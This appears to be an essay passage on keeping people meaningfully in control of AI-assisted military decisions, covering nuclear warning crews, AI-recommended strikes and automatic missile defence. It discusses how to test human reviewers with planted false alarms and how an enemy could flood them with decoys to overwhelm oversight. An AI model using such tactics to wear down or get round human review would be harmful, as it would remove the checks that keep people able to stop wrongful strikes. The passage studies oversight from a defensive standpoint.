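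Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates a reviewer's skill from her readiness to say no. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies it to people who work with AI advice, and shows how two analysts can get the same results with different thresholds for accepting evidence. The measure of skill is

sensitivity = *z*(*d*) − *z*(*r*)

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A reviewer who stops 70 per cent of wrong targets and 5 per cent of correct ones scores 2.2. One who stops 90 and 40 per cent scores only 1.5. She catches more errors, but she is worse at telling wrong targets from correct ones, and mostly just refuses more. The die scores zero. Training should raise the score. How readily reviewers say no is a matter of policy, because it depends on how many good targets the army will give up to prevent a bad strike.

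### Nuclear use

A person can exercise judgement before anyone activates a system, when an action needs approval, or while the system runs. For nuclear weapons, a leader's approval is essential, but the conditions are hardest to meet at that point. The seven minutes in Blair's timeline are too short to meet the time condition unless the president can safely wait. The list of options also has to include not launching, or the president has no workable alternative to approval.

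The people who judge the warning need the other conditions most. They should see satellite and radar reports before software merges them, and be able to report "we don't know" without being reprimanded as Petrov was. The log should record what each sensor showed and when each officer learned of it.

Testers can present warning crews with planted false alarms, but they also have to include simulated real attacks, because otherwise a crew that dismissed everything would score perfectly. The test equipment has to be physically separate from the live system, since a simulated attack on live screens caused the scare of 1979.

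No test can show that the process is safe enough. For a government to be 95 per cent confident that crews would confirm fewer than one false alarm in 10,000, the crews would have to get about 30,000 exercises right in a row. Nobody can test a president even 60 times. The sensible response is to design the procedure so that one person's mistake can't start a war, and to use exercises to find weak points in it.

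### A planned strike

The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to approve a target that an ally's software has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. Her legal officer has 30 seconds to advise her. The article says that published Australian doctrine doesn't yet set a standard for this decision and offers draft procedures that units could try. One is a list of five questions for the legal officer, starting with whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". Others are a second person's approval for riskier strikes and a record of the model, its confidence and the evidence used to verify the target.

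These are good ideas, but five questions in 30 seconds leave six seconds for each. The last question is what the officer would want to know with ten more seconds. If the answer is important, the commander should take the ten seconds. The article also suggests flagging recommendations based on suspect data, but a flag "does not stop the strike" and only adds paperwork and perhaps a later review. For a building that will still be there tomorrow, it would be safer to hold the strike until someone has checked the data.

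In the workshop strike, human involvement would be enough if the commander approved the strike on condition that the crew saw no civilians in the ten minutes before release, and the crew had a clear order that bringing the bomb home counts as a successful flight. The condition would give the commander fresh information from a source the ranking program never used, and a third choice besides yes and no. To test the arrangement, the army could give 60 crews in simulators a target whose occupants have changed since the briefing, and count how many release the bomb.

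### Automatic missile defence

Here a person should mostly exercise judgement before activation and supervise afterwards. The conditions apply first to the captain, who sets the zone, target type and duration hours ahead. He needs time, current air traffic information and a good idea of what his system mistakes for missiles. He also needs to be able to refuse to switch on automatic mode, so his superiors have to accept that he may turn back from the strait instead.

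While the system runs, the operator needs a fast way to stop it. Testers can send a simulated airliner into the zone and measure the time from its first appearance until the operator switches the system off. The slowest runs matter more than the average, because if an interceptor would launch after 30 seconds, the one operator in ten who takes 40 is too late even if the average is 15. The exercise also needs simulated missiles that look real, since an operator who switches the system off at every doubt would pass the airliner test but leave the ship undefended.

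When there is no time for review, Ghanem supports automatic action within preset limits, mainly for steps that people can easily undo or that an independent mechanism can verify. Nobody can undo a missile launch, so automatic fire is hard to justify unless the system's measurements reliably distinguish missiles from aircraft. They failed to do so over Iraq in 2003.

### Cost, speed and the enemy

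All this takes staff. Langer and colleagues add that results from one setting may not carry over to another. An army can save money by checking the easily observed signs first. If the typical review lasts 20 seconds and nobody opens the original pictures, the army doesn't need to spend 600 hours measuring how often reviewers detect errors. If the signs look good, it can plant errors in exercises it would hold anyway.

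Reviewers could also examine a sample thoroughly instead of approving everything quickly. With 100 hours for 1,000 recommendations, they can spend six minutes on each or two hours on 50. Ghanem hypothesizes that at high volume, sampling within strict limits will catch more errors than case-by-case approval. Sampling suits actions that people can reverse, such as blocking an internet address. It is much harder to accept for bombing, because 950 of the 1,000 strikes would go ahead unchecked.

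The more serious objection is that human involvement slows decisions, and American military doctrine now reflects it. Under revised targeting guidance approved in April 2026, AI is expected to initiate actions while people monitor it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The guidance says that the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". There is evidence that AI can do well without human help. In a 2025 contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems working alone found 54 of 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software, as Ghanem reports.

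But a strike on a factory usually loses little by waiting, and the ship's captain can set his limits in advance. Mobile launchers are harder because some will escape during a review, and their missiles may kill people whom a faster strike would have saved. An army that knows its detection rate can weigh those deaths against the mistaken strikes that the review prevents.

An enemy could also exploit the conditions. It might flood reviewers with decoys, or keep civilians near its launchers because it knows that crews will hold fire. The law already obliges attackers to take civilians into account, so abandoning the tests wouldn't remove that second advantage. Decoys are partly a reason to check more carefully. If an enemy puts out 200 inflatable launchers beside 20 real ones, an army that bombs everything its software identifies as a launcher may waste ten bombs out of every eleven. Testers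 should include a flood of decoys in the exercise to find out how many files a day reviewers can handle before they start approving strikes on decoys.

Publishing the scores would show an enemy which weaknesses to exploit, and Ghanem warns that an opponent who learns the test cases can prepare against them. Governments can publish the standard they require, keep the cases and results secret, change the cases often, and let legislators and inspectors with security clearance see the scores.
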